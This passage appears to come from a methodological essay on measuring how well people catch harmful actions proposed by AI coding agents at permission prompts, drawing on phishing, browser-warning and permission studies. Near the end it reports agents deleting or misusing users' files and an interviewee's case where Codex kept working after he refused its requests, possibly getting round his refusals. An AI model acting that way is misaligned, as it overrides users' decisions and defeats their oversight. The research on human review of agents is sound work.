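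Orne avoided this problem by questioning people who never took part in the experiment. Researchers recruit them from the same population as the participants, show them the materials, explain the procedure, and ask what the study is about and how they would behave. Their guesses can't come from their own behaviour, because they haven't done the task. If most of them say "You want to see whether I'd catch the bad deletion", the cover story doesn't hide the study's purpose. If their predictions closely match what real participants did, demand effects could plausibly explain the results, though the match doesn't prove that they do.

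### Creating demand on purpose

Researchers can also assume that participants will guess what a study is testing, and measure how much this could affect the results. In 2018, the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed deliberately creating demand effects by telling some participants that the researchers expect more of a behaviour and telling others that they expect less. If the ordinary version of the study gives weaker hints than these messages do, its result without demand effects should lie between the results of the two groups.

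Suppose researchers are comparing an ordinary prompt with a new one that lists who will lose access to a folder.

| Refusals of the harmful deletion | "We expect people to refuse less often" | "We expect people to refuse more often" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 28% | 36% |
| New prompt | 45% | 55% |

The smallest difference consistent with these figures is 45 − 36, or 9 percentage points, and the largest is 55 − 28, or 27 points. Sampling error would widen this range. Even if participants' efforts to please the researchers distorted the comparison as much as these figures allow, the new prompt would still have increased refusals. If the new prompt's lower figure had been 33%, the smallest difference would have been −3 points, and demand effects alone could have produced the apparent improvement.

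The method assumes that people move in the direction the message suggests. Orne's observation that volunteers sometimes overcorrect is a reason to doubt this, particularly when the message is blunt. Approval studies have a more specific problem, because a message about refusals also reveals that refusing is the behaviour under study. Someone who reads "We expect people to refuse less often" may start checking every prompt. Both messages could then raise the catch rate above what it would be in a well-disguised study, and the true figure would lie outside the range, so the study also needs a group that receives no message.

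These bounds also don't measure trust. Even if every participant in the table believed that the researchers had a backup of the folder, the figures would not show it.

### Deception and debriefing

A cover story withholds information that participants might want before they agree to take part. *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* argues that researchers can ethically run simulated attacks on people without the usual informed consent, provided they minimise the risks, protect confidentiality and privacy, let potential participants opt out beforehand, and debrief those who took part.

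An approval study can usually meet these conditions more easily than a phishing experiment can, because it doesn't have to reach participants unannounced. The consent form can truthfully say that the study looks at how people work with an AI agent and that the researchers will explain some details at the end. Researchers can also intercept the planted action so that pressing Allow deletes nothing. But if cautious people are more likely to opt out of a study that admits to withholding details, the remaining participants will be more trusting than average.

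Researchers should debrief participants soon after the session. A participant who approved the deletion may believe they destroyed five colleagues' work, and one who refused it may keep distrusting a product that never misbehaved. The researchers should explain what they staged and why, confirm that nothing was lost, and let people withdraw their data. They should also report the number of withdrawals, because the catch rate will rise if participants who missed the harmful action are more likely to withdraw out of embarrassment.

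Once people know that researchers plant harmful actions, they will look for one whenever they take the same kind of test. They may also tell others. Orne counted campus gossip among the cues that shape participants' behaviour, and paid online workers can share what they know just as easily. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the catch rate rises between the first participants and the last. The problem is harder for a company that tests its own employees, because the whole office may know about the planted actions after the first debriefing.

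Postponing the debriefing until everyone has finished protects the data but leaves people misinformed for longer. That might be acceptable for a few days after a harmless practice task, but it is much harder to justify when participants think they have damaged something real.

### Screening out the careless

Online studies usually include questions to catch inattentive participants, and researchers discard the data from anyone who fails them. In an approval study, this may exclude the people whose behaviour matters most. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (Matsuura, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2021) tested the same concern in phishing research.

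Six hundred people took part, half from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and half from Prolific, two services that pay people for short online tasks. Participants answered questions about themselves and their security habits, then judged whether each of 14 emails was phishing. Seven of the emails were phishing, and participants knew there would be some but not how many.

The researchers hid several checks in the questionnaire. They classed participants as dishonest for finishing in under three minutes or giving a meaningless answer when asked for a reason. One item was the instruction "Please select 'Never' for this question." The hardest check looked like an ordinary question about whether the participant had attended a lecture on information literacy, but it was followed by a long definition that ended with an instruction to choose the third option. That option was "I do not know", so a few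 people could have passed by answering honestly without reading the instruction.

| Result of the checks | MTurk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 122 | 13 |
| Honest, but failed the hidden instruction | 34 | 122 |
| Passed everything | 143 | 164 |

(The table leaves out one person from each service who failed the easy check but passed the hard one.) The hidden instruction would have excluded 19% of honest participants on MTurk and 43% on Prolific.

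Those exclusions would have changed the results. On MTurk, honest people who failed the hidden instruction judged both phishing and genuine emails with significantly different accuracy from those who passed it. On Prolific, the two groups differed only on genuine emails. Matsuura and colleagues found no general rule for how screening alters a result, so researchers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

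Screening also changed the makeup of the sample. Among honest MTurk participants, 28% of those without IT work experience failed the hidden instruction, compared with 12% of those with it. The failure rate was 31% for those without a college degree and 15% for those with one. The paper also lists older people among those more likely to fail, but its counts show almost no difference by age.

Suppose that 43% of the people in an approval study would fail such a check, the same share that failed on Prolific, and that they catch 5% of planted actions while everyone else catches 30%. The true catch rate is about 19%, but a researcher who excludes everyone who failed will report 30%, which is the rate for careful readers only. People who don't read the question add noise to a test of memory or logic, but an approval study needs to include them because not reading is one of the main ways that harmful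 actions get through.

Keeping everyone isn't a good answer either. Many of the dishonest MTurk participants called every email phishing, which gave them a high detection rate that had nothing to do with skill. *Careless Responding* warns that leaving in careless participants often creates or inflates findings. Suppose half of 80 attentive people approve a harmful action, regardless of how much they say they trust the agent, and 16 of the 80 give it the highest trust rating. Then add 20 people who press Allow on everything and choose the highest rating on every scale. Now 28 of the 36 people with the highest trust rating approve the action (78%), compared with half of everyone else. The study would appear to show that trust leads people to approve harm, but the 20 careless participants account for the whole pattern.

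Researchers also can't assume that the two kinds of error will roughly cancel out. In *Why don't we care more about carelessness?* (2020), nearly a quarter of participants in one study showed signs of careless responding, and excluding them changed the conclusions in "significant yet unpredictable ways".

An ordinary user who approves everything unread and a paid participant who clicks through a study to collect the fee produce the same approval data. The difference shows in whether they did the rest of the work. If someone organised the drive sensibly and answered an open question about it in their own words, their unread approvals are probably close to what they would do in ordinary use and should stay in the results. We can learn very little from the approvals of someone who left the drive untouched and pasted in text from a website. Researchers should therefore exclude people only for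 failing at the main task, by a rule set before looking at any decisions, and report the catch rate with and without those people.

The checks can also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Matsuura and colleagues point out that participants who notice several checks may become more attentive than in an ordinary survey. A trick question before the first approval prompt leads people to expect more tricks, so any such check should come after the last prompt.

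## What changes when nothing real is at stake?

A participant who lets an agent delete invented files may fully understand the deletion and have sensible reasons to allow it. Nobody needs the files, the researchers will probably reset the machine afterwards, and the fee is the same whatever happens. Suppose a study pays a flat $5 for organising a drive, which takes 20 minutes plus the time spent on the agent's 40 approval prompts. A participant who spends two seconds on each prompt finishes in about 21 minutes and earns about $14 an hour, while one who spends 30 seconds on each takes 40 minutes and earns $7.50 an hour. The paid testers in Anthropic's study may have reasoned the same way.

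### Effort, risk and comprehension

Most people probably try less hard when nothing is at stake, particularly if they earn a flat fee. If they skip prompts, both the catch rate and d′ will fall, as they do when people click from habit. A few volunteers, like Orne's, will instead try harder than usual.

A person can also read a prompt carefully, see that the action is dangerous and approve it because the danger doesn't affect them. This raises the criterion without changing d′. The penalty for a miss, which is part of the formula for the best criterion, has dropped to zero. The penalty for a false refusal may have dropped too, since the unfinished work isn't the participant's either. People will probably lean towards approving if refusing makes the session longer, but otherwise they may refuse anything slightly odd.

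Invented files can affect how well participants understand a proposed action, even when they are trying hard. A user working on their own drive may know that two colleagues edit "Old drafts" every Friday, but a study participant has to learn this from a briefing. Participants will understand less than real users if the briefing omits such facts, and possibly more if they have just read them.

Answers also become harder to score. A participant who answers "no" to "Will anyone lose work?" is wrong about the story but correct that no real person will lose work. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking separately what would happen to the people in the story and what the participant thinks will really happen.

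### Playing a role or using your own bank account

The best-known test of role play in security research comes from online banking. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) recruited 67 customers of one bank, nearly all of them students, and paid each $25 to look up information on its website. Some played a doctor and logged in with a test account. Others played the same role but were also told that the doctor wanted to protect his password. The rest used their own accounts.

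Over three logins, the researchers showed everyone increasingly strong signs that the connection was unsafe. They first removed the browser's signs of a secure connection, such as the lock icon. Next, they also removed the personal image that the bank told customers to check for. Finally, they replaced the password page with a full-page warning that advised people not to continue.

| Group | Size at the start | Entered the password without the image | Entered the password despite the warning |
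|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19 | 18 of 18 (100%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Role play with a security hint | 20 | 17 of 17 (100%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Own account | 28 | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

(The later totals are smaller because the researchers left out people whose responses they couldn't confirm.)

Schechter and colleagues concluded that people behave less securely when they play a role. In the two role-playing groups combined, 63% ignored the warning, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. The difference was statistically significant on a score that counted how many signs of danger each person ignored (P = 0.037). But the role players with the security hint, who were the least careful, contributed a lot to that result. The difference between people using their own accounts and role players without the hint, which is the cleaner comparison, was not significant (P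 = 0.184).

The gap in that comparison is 19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11 points in the opposite direction to 50 points. A study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. The experiment therefore makes an effect of role play plausible, but the size of that effect remains very uncertain.

The true gap may be larger than the measured one. Three people in the own-account group reported entering their passwords at the warning, but the software recorded no password, and the researchers excluded them. The share of the group that went ahead would be 32% if all three had stopped and 44% if all three had gone ahead. A few role players forgot their instructions and logged in to their own accounts, but the researchers still counted them as role players. Three more people refused to sign the consent form because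 they were worried about their banking data, and they would probably have been among the most careful.

Stakes seem to have mattered only when the danger was obvious. When the lock icon was missing, all 27 people who used their own accounts and whose responses the researchers could confirm still entered their passwords, presumably because they hadn't noticed the danger. The same may be true of approvals. People who own the files might refuse to erase a whole drive but still not know that colleagues use "Old drafts". A study with invented files would then understate refusals of obvious dangers more than refusals of subtle ones. This is only a guess from a small experiment, though, and the signs of danger always came in the same order, so people may already have been suspicious by the time they saw the warning.

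A study in which people use their real accounts still differs from everyday life. The participants sat in a university building and had read that the researchers wouldn't record sensitive information. Patrick argued in *Commentary on new usable security research* that the study overestimates how often people would ignore the bank's indicators in everyday use, because its designers misunderstood how people behave as research participants.

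### Study passwords and real ones

Fahl and colleagues (2013), in *On the Ecological Validity of a Password Study*, asked students to imagine enrolling at a new university and to create passwords for it. They then compared the passwords of 645 participants with those the same people used at their own university. The study passwords were generally a reasonable guide to the real ones, although a sizeable minority of people chose something quite unlike their usual passwords. Telling people that the study was about security made no detectable difference.

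This result is more encouraging than the banking experiment, but it may not carry over to approving an agent's actions. Most people make up passwords out of habit, which takes no more effort in a study than anywhere else. The decision to open a sharing panel and check who uses a folder depends much more on whether the answer matters.

Researchers often have to work without real stakes. *A Systematic Literature Review of Empirical Methods and Risk Representation* (Distler, Fassl and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 284 security and privacy papers from five leading conferences, published between 2014 and 2018. Studies that described behaviour mostly relied on risks participants already faced, while experiments mostly simulated the risk.

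Distler and colleagues identified six ways of making participants feel at risk: assigned tasks, prototypes, imagined scenarios, deception, teaching people about a danger, and rewards for behaving securely. Researchers rarely used the last three. Only four of the papers replicated an earlier study in full, and one in part, so readers can seldom tell whether a result would hold if participants had more or less to lose.

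### When payment changes performance

Paying people for good decisions gives them a real stake, but it often doesn't improve their performance. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance. Payment tended to help when people could do better by trying harder, as in memory tests, clerical work and spotting errors. It did little when a task was so easy that everyone already did well, or so hard that effort didn't help.

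Payment should help people find a dangerous input in a prompt, because the task is much like spotting errors and the evidence is on the screen. It may help much less when they have to connect a request with something the agent did ten steps earlier. Offering some money instead of none also made a difference more often than increasing an existing payment, so a small bonus may provide most of the benefit of a large one.

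Paying for correct answers may change which test format looks best. In one study in the review, people memorised a list of 28 checks that accountants make. Those who earned ten cents for each correct item, plus a chance of a bonus, recalled an average of 12.0 items, against 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When people only had to recognise the items on a new list, the incentive barely helped (16.3 against 15.8). An open question about a deletion relies on recall and a multiple-choice question mostly on recognition, so a bonus for correct answers could raise scores much more on the open question than on the multiple-choice one.

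More effort sometimes makes decisions worse. In another study, people predicted which students had won honours, using a formula they could follow or ignore that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right, while those who earned ten cents for each correct answer tended to trust their own judgement and got 63%. A user with a sound rule, such as never letting an agent send files outside the company, could make the same mistake if the prospect of a bonus led them to judge each case individually.

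Real money also changes what people want to do, regardless of how hard they think. When payment affected choices between gambles, it nearly always made people more cautious. In a shopping study, 31% of people said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% did when they had to pay. Participants in Yan's simulated day didn't pay for the $25 lounge pass, so they may have approved it more often than they would have with their own money.

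Camerer and Hogarth call their selection of studies opportunistic, and later research hasn't settled the matter. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues, which found that payment makes people perform worse at interesting tasks. A game about catching a rogue agent might count as interesting, but approving an agent's fiftieth file operation probably wouldn't.

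### Four ways to create stakes

The simplest way to give participants something to lose is to give them a bonus at the start and deduct money for each harmful action they approve. A $10 bonus for 300 people costs up to $3,000. The larger problem is that the payment rules reveal what the study measures, so people start looking for harmful actions. Researchers can hide the study's purpose by basing the payment on the state of the drive at the end of the task, with a deduction for any file that should be there but isn't. A participant who allows a bad deletion then loses money because a file is missing, which is also why a real user would be upset. But participants may still feel less ownership of money they received ten minutes ago than of their own files.

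Mistaken refusals need a consequence too, and a delay is the most realistic one. When a participant refuses an action, the agent might take a minute to find another way to do the job. If participants refused harmless actions as often as people with the Ledger did, this would add about two and a half minutes to a session with 18 harmless actions. It's better to delay the work after every refusal, because a delay after only the mistaken ones would show participants which refusals were right. Even then, a delay matters more to participants paid a flat fee than to those paid by the hour.

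Participants can also bring *copies of their own files*. They will know who uses a folder and why it matters, which no briefing can fully reproduce. But the researchers then have to store private data safely and work out the correct decision separately for each person's files. The most private people will stay away, as three did from the banking study, and others may bring only files they don't care about. Some harms will also feel more real than others, because deleting a copy does no harm if the original is safe at home, but sending it to a stranger would be a real loss of privacy.

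The last option is to have participants *make something they will need later*. They might spend half an hour writing notes, let the agent tidy their folder, and then use the notes in a paid test. If the agent deleted the notes, they would lose half an hour's work and the chance of a better score. The sessions take longer, so less patient participants may drop out. Participants will also remember a file they wrote that morning far better than most users remember what is on a shared drive, so they may catch deletions that they would miss at work. The notes belong only to them, so the study can't show how carefully people protect their colleagues' files.

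### A bonus that rewards refusing everything

Any payment scheme makes some mistakes more expensive than others, and participants will adapt to it. Suppose each participant starts with $10 and sees 20 proposed actions, half of them harmful. They lose $1 for each harmful action they approve and 10 cents for each harmless one they refuse, which is reasonable because losing files is worse than losing a few seconds.

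Someone who refuses everything without reading keeps $9.00. Someone who refuses 76% of harmful actions and 14% of harmless ones, as people with the Ledger did, keeps $7.44. With the same d′, the best strategy under the standard model is to be far more suspicious and refuse about 99% of harmful actions and 66% of harmless ones. That would leave about $9.20, which is 20 cents more than refusing everything, and the reading would take 11 minutes at 33 seconds a prompt.

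Participants don't need to do this calculation. If the screen displays their balance, they will see it fall by a dollar after a bad approval and by ten cents after an unnecessary refusal. If they then start refusing every action without reading it, the study would report a catch rate near 100%.

Making both mistakes cost $1 fixes the problem when half of the actions are harmful, but creates the opposite one when harm is rare.

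| Harmful actions, out of 20 | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false refusal | Refuse everything | Approve everything | Read, and decide as people with the Ledger did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 | 10¢ | $9.00 | $0 | $7.44 |
| 10 | $1 | $1 | $0 | $0 | $6.16 |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | $0 | $8.00 | $6.96 |
| 2 | $1 | 11¢ | $8.02 | $8.00 | $9.23 |

(The table shows what people keep from the $10, on average, if the balance can't fall below zero.)

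Refusing everything and approving everything cost a participant the same amount when the number of harmful actions times the cost of a miss equals the number of harmless actions times the cost of a false refusal. With two harmful actions and 18 harmless ones, if a miss costs $1, a false refusal should cost about 11 cents. Participants then earn more by reading the actions than by refusing or approving all of them.

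However, this balance rewards participants for a criterion near zero, so how readily they refuse reflects the payment rules more than their own caution. Researchers can use the scheme to compare how well people tell harmful from harmless actions with two different prompts, but they shouldn't present the catch rate as an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

### Making an action look real while stopping it

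Schechter and colleagues let people believe that their bank passwords were at risk without putting the passwords at risk. Their central rule was that participants could only be safer than they believed. A small program on the same laptop sat between the browser and the bank. It removed the signs of security from the page, but it always connected to the bank securely and checked that the site was genuine. It recorded whether someone submitted a password, but not the password itself. The researchers also asked whether the number of pennies in a participant's bank balance was odd or even, instead of asking for the balance.

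An approval study can put similar software between the agent and the drive. When a participant allows the deletion, the software records the click, hides the "Old drafts" folder without deleting it, and reports to the agent that the deletion worked. It has to hide the folder everywhere, including in search results, because a participant who finds it will stop taking later prompts seriously. The software should also block every action if it crashes, and the agent shouldn't have a password or network connection that lets it reach anything outside the study.

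A simpler method, which Anthropic used, is to change only the text of the prompt, so that approving a dangerous command never runs it. But the agent's context still contains the harmless action it proposed, and its next message may describe that action instead of the one in the prompt. Careful readers, who are also the most likely to have read the prompt, may notice the mismatch.

An ethics board would want to know what happens if the interception fails, what the software records, and whether a study without deception could answer the same question. It would also ask what participants will believe they have lost, and for how long. Believing for a few minutes that an invented folder is gone is a minor matter, but it is more serious for participants to believe that an agent has sent their own medical letters to a stranger, even if the researchers explain the truth at the end of the session.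 Distler and colleagues cite the psychologist Christensen's argument that researchers should avoid deception altogether in studies of personal information, which would rule out some of the most realistic designs.

Participants may object to a study even if a review board approved it. In one phishing experiment, a board let researchers send students fake messages that seemed to come from friends, without asking for consent first. Many of the students felt angry and violated when they found out.

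The board would also ask how participants are paid. Participants should be able to stop at any point and keep their fee, as they could in the banking study, although Schechter and colleagues suspected that some felt obliged to finish anyway. A scheme that deducts money for missing a staged attack could leave a low-paid online worker with very little for an hour's work. Researchers can pay everyone the full bonus at the end, but if later participants hear about this, they will know that missing an attack won't reduce their pay.

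## What can field data show that a laboratory cannot?

Field data show how people respond when an agent does real tasks on their own drives. These users have something to lose even without a bonus scheme, and they may answer the agent's prompts for months instead of an hour. But researchers usually don't know which of the agent's actions were harmful or what the user understood.

| | Laboratory study | Ordinary use |
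|---|---|---|
| Tasks and files | Researchers supply them | They belong to the user |
| Exposure to prompts | Minutes or hours | Months |
| Harmful actions | As many as the study needs | Rare |
| Correct decision | Researchers know it in advance | Usually nobody records it |
| Who gets which prompt | Researchers assign people at random | Usually depends on the product and the user's settings |
| What the person understood | Researchers can ask | Logs don't show it |

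Experiments run during ordinary use combine some advantages of field and laboratory studies. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the request was polite or the button text made clear that they had a choice. They were more likely to consent when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, which the researchers attributed to habit. If the groups were equal, about 6,700 users saw each version, enough to detect a difference of two or three percentage points.

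Böhme and Köpsell used response time and visits to the help page as signs of attention. Response time works better for ruling out understanding than for proving it. Someone who accepts a page of text in half a second can't have read it, but someone who takes a minute may have been doing something else.

In a smaller experiment, researchers can also ask participants what they remember choosing and whether they regret it. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) tested cookie dialogs on 150 university students. Those who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more uses of their data than the control group, were worse at recalling what they had chosen, and regretted it more often. The field experiment measured neither recall nor regret, so it couldn't distinguish deliberate consent from consent the user would later regret.

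### What 25 million browser warnings showed

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) counted how often people bypassed security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings shown over about two months to users who shared usage data with the browser makers.

| Warning | Bypassed in Firefox | Bypassed in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
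| Phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| No verified secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory studies had suggested that people were far more careless. In one, 55% to 60% of participants bypassed an earlier version of Firefox's SSL warning. In the replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 80% did, and 46% of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

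Akhawe and Felt attribute part of the gap to the artificial setting, but other things differed too. Mozilla had reworded the warning since the laboratory studies, and only about 1% of Firefox users shared their data. The laboratory participants also had a task to finish for the researcher, while people at home could go to another website. So the drop from 80% to 33% doesn't measure the effect of the laboratory alone, but it shows that laboratory participants can look more careless than ordinary users. That is a reason not to assume that Claude Code's users would refuse as few dangerous commands as Anthropic's paid testers did.

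The malware figures are easier to interpret than the SSL figures because malware warnings were almost never false alarms, so nearly everyone who bypassed one made a mistake. SSL warnings often come from harmless websites that are badly configured, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones did. Approval logs have the same problem, because whether deleting the "Old drafts" folder does harm depends on who uses it.

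Field data can also mislead, depending on what researchers count. Akhawe and Felt's first measurement put Firefox's SSL bypass rate at 4.3%, because it included warnings inside small embedded parts of a page, which users might not notice. Counting only full-page warnings raised the rate to 33.0%. Chrome's bypass rate for malware warnings varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, although the warning's design stayed the same. The researchers think the rate depended on which sites were on Google's list of dangerous sites at the time.

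Bypass rates also depend on whether a product saves users' decisions. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one suspicious site but bypasses the warning on another and visits it nine times. The same behaviour would produce a bypass rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

*Your Reputation Precedes You*, a later study of Chrome field data by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that people bypassed about a fifth of malware warnings on average, and that the rate varied with their browsing history. An approval study could similarly record whether a user had ever opened the folder that an agent proposes to delete.

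Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it in ordinary use rose from 37% to 62%. But eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that comprehension remained disappointing for every warning text tested. People behaved more safely without understanding the danger much better, which Google couldn't have learned from the logs alone.

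### Asking people about their own week

A study of phone permissions shows how to add comprehension questions without disturbing ordinary use. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people modified Android phones to use with their own SIM cards, accounts and apps. For a week, the phones recorded each time an app used a permission, about 27 million times in all. The advertisement for the study didn't mention security or privacy.

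The phones took occasional screenshots when an app requested one of 12 sensitive permissions. The team had wanted to question people during the week, but feared that this would reveal what the study was about. A week later, participants looked at 10 to 15 of these screenshots and said what they had been doing and what they thought the app was doing. On the next page, they saw what the app had accessed and said whether they had expected it and would have prevented it.

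The question about the app tested participants' comprehension of real events, because their answers could be checked against the phone's log. They answered before learning what had happened, but had to rely on a screenshot and their memory.

Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, for a total of 149 of 423 requests (35%). For 79 of those 149, they thought the app didn't need the access. These refusals were hypothetical, so nobody had to put up with an app that stopped working. The screenshots were also selected automatically to cover a wide range of apps and permissions, so 35% isn't an estimate of the share participants would block across all requests.

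About three quarters of the requests came when users had no sign that the app was running, so users could hardly have expected them. The apps made requests involving the 12 sensitive permissions about every 20 seconds, which is far too often to prompt the user each time.

Researchers could use the same method with agents. The software would save a few of each user's approval prompts and record what the actions changed. At the end of the week, the user would see each prompt again, predict what the action changed, and then see the recorded result. This would test understanding of prompts the user really answered, though some people would read them more carefully the second time.

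### Why an approval rate can't measure comprehension

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. An earlier Anthropic article, written after the February 2026 release of Claude Opus 4.6, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

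If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9% of requests. An approval rate of 97% could come from people who reject every harmful request or from people who reject none of them.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |
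| Catches all harm, but also refuses some harmless actions | 100% | 2.9% | 97.0% |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 97.0% |
| Refuses only harmless actions | 0% | 3.0% | 97.0% |

At that base rate, people who refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests must be refusing at least 29 harmless ones.

An approval rate can still set an upper limit on the catch rate. People can't refuse more harmful requests than they refuse in total, so the catch rate is at most the refusal rate divided by the base rate of harmful requests. If 10% of requests were harmful, users who refused 3% of all requests could have caught at most 30% of the harmful ones. If the base rate were below 3%, the same refusal rate would set no limit, because users could have caught every harmful request.

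Many users also have settings that stop some prompts from appearing. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

These settings affect the approval rate the way Firefox's memory for trusted sites does. Suppose a user approves the same routine command 97 times and refuses three other requests, for an approval rate of 97%. If she had clicked "don't ask again" the first time, the log would contain one approval and three refusals, a rate of 25%. We therefore can't tell whether the approval rate rose from 93% to 97% because users became less careful. The agent's proposals may have improved, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

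Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This is more informative than an approval rate, but it covers only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones, the reported percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones, which reverses the comparison. Users also choose their own mode, and may choose differently for risky work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

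Real examples of overreach are hard to collect. For an earlier test of auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 from its employees' sessions, alongside a sample of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The 52 were actions that an employee had refused or that someone had later flagged. Choosing examples this way is reasonable for testing software, but it can't show how often people catch overreach, because an employee's refusal was one of the ways an action got into the set.

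### Damage reports and interviews

People who lose files to a coding agent sometimes report it publicly. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports about coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone.

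The researchers judged that user review was part of the cause in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, so six reports must have involved both. One of the 31 involved a command to run a file called "setup.py". The prompt looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever code was inside the file to run. Players of the browser game did worst on a similar command, so this kind of request would be good to test.

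The 31 reports show that prompts can fail to tell people what they need to know. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the sessions in which an uninformative prompt did no harm. We also can't conclude from the counts of 80 and 31 that skipping prompts is more dangerous than showing bad ones without knowing how many people skipped prompts and how many saw bad ones.

Self-selection also affects which incidents people report. Someone who refuses a bad deletion has little reason to write about it, so the reports contain many bad actions that users missed and few that they caught. People who never notice the damage can't report it either. Among reports that showed whether the user was aware of the harm, the user noticed it immediately in 83% and never found out in 8%. Security researchers reported the cases in that 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm could be much higher.

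The researchers also inferred the causes from the written accounts. A person who has just lost a year's work may sincerely believe that the prompt was unclear even though they hadn't read it. To establish that the wording was at fault, researchers would have to show the prompt to other people and ask them to predict what would happen.

Interviews are better for finding out what people think they are doing. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or nonexistent.

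The two results aren't directly comparable because the interviewees could explain themselves, while the survey offered fixed answers. Neither measures comprehension. One interviewee had approved an action, but the agent did something other than what he expected. When he approved it, he might reasonably have said he understood the request.

The 107 people who went on to the survey's questions about permissions gave these answers, among others:

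| What people said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| Read the requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Even within one survey, the results depend on what people are asked. Far more people said they paid close attention than said they read carefully. Many of those who "pay close attention" may be looking for something specific, such as the word "delete".

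The survey can't show what respondents do at a real prompt. They volunteered, often through professional contacts or online groups, and may have stronger opinions about permissions than most users. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed an attention check, which may have removed some of the least careful readers.

The answers can still suggest experiments. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to allow deletion. People may therefore miss a harmful request if it is only to read something, such as a file of customer records with a dull name. An experiment could compare that request with an equally harmful request to delete something.

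One interviewee's experience also raises a problem for studies that end once a person approves or refuses a request. He refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which eventually stopped asking but continued with the work. He couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or had got round his refusals. Laboratory studies usually count a refusal as preventing the harm, but in ordinary use the agent may try again in a different way. Field studies should record whether the harm still happened.

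### Planting test prompts in real work

Researchers could measure a catch rate in ordinary use by adding harmless test prompts to people's real work. Airports already test security screeners this way, using software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report the weapon, the software reveals that it was fictional. Otherwise, it notifies the screener of the miss. The airport can therefore measure the catch rate without sending real weapons through security.

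Companies test their staff in a similar way by sending fake phishing emails and recording who clicks. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues published a randomised trial that ran ten such campaigns over eight months, with more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Employees who received training after falling for a test failed later ones only slightly less often than those who received none. The trial shows that researchers can assign people at random and measure rare mistakes during ordinary work, although a click doesn't reveal what the employee thought the email was.

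An agent's approval prompts would work much like the X-ray images. At a moment chosen at random in advance, the software would hold back the agent's next real request and show a test prompt instead, such as a request to delete a shared folder. It would record the answer, explain the test, and show the real request.

Large organisations could do this at a realistic base rate. If 2,000 employees each answer 30 prompts a day, they answer 60,000 in total. One test per 1,000 prompts would give 60 tests a day, or 600 in ten working days, and a typical employee would see one about every seven weeks. If nobody gets more than one of the 600 tests and people catch 20% of them, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

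Each harmful test prompt needs a matched harmless version, shown to other employees. The action must also fit the session. If the test prompt names a folder that doesn't exist, people may refuse because of the odd name.

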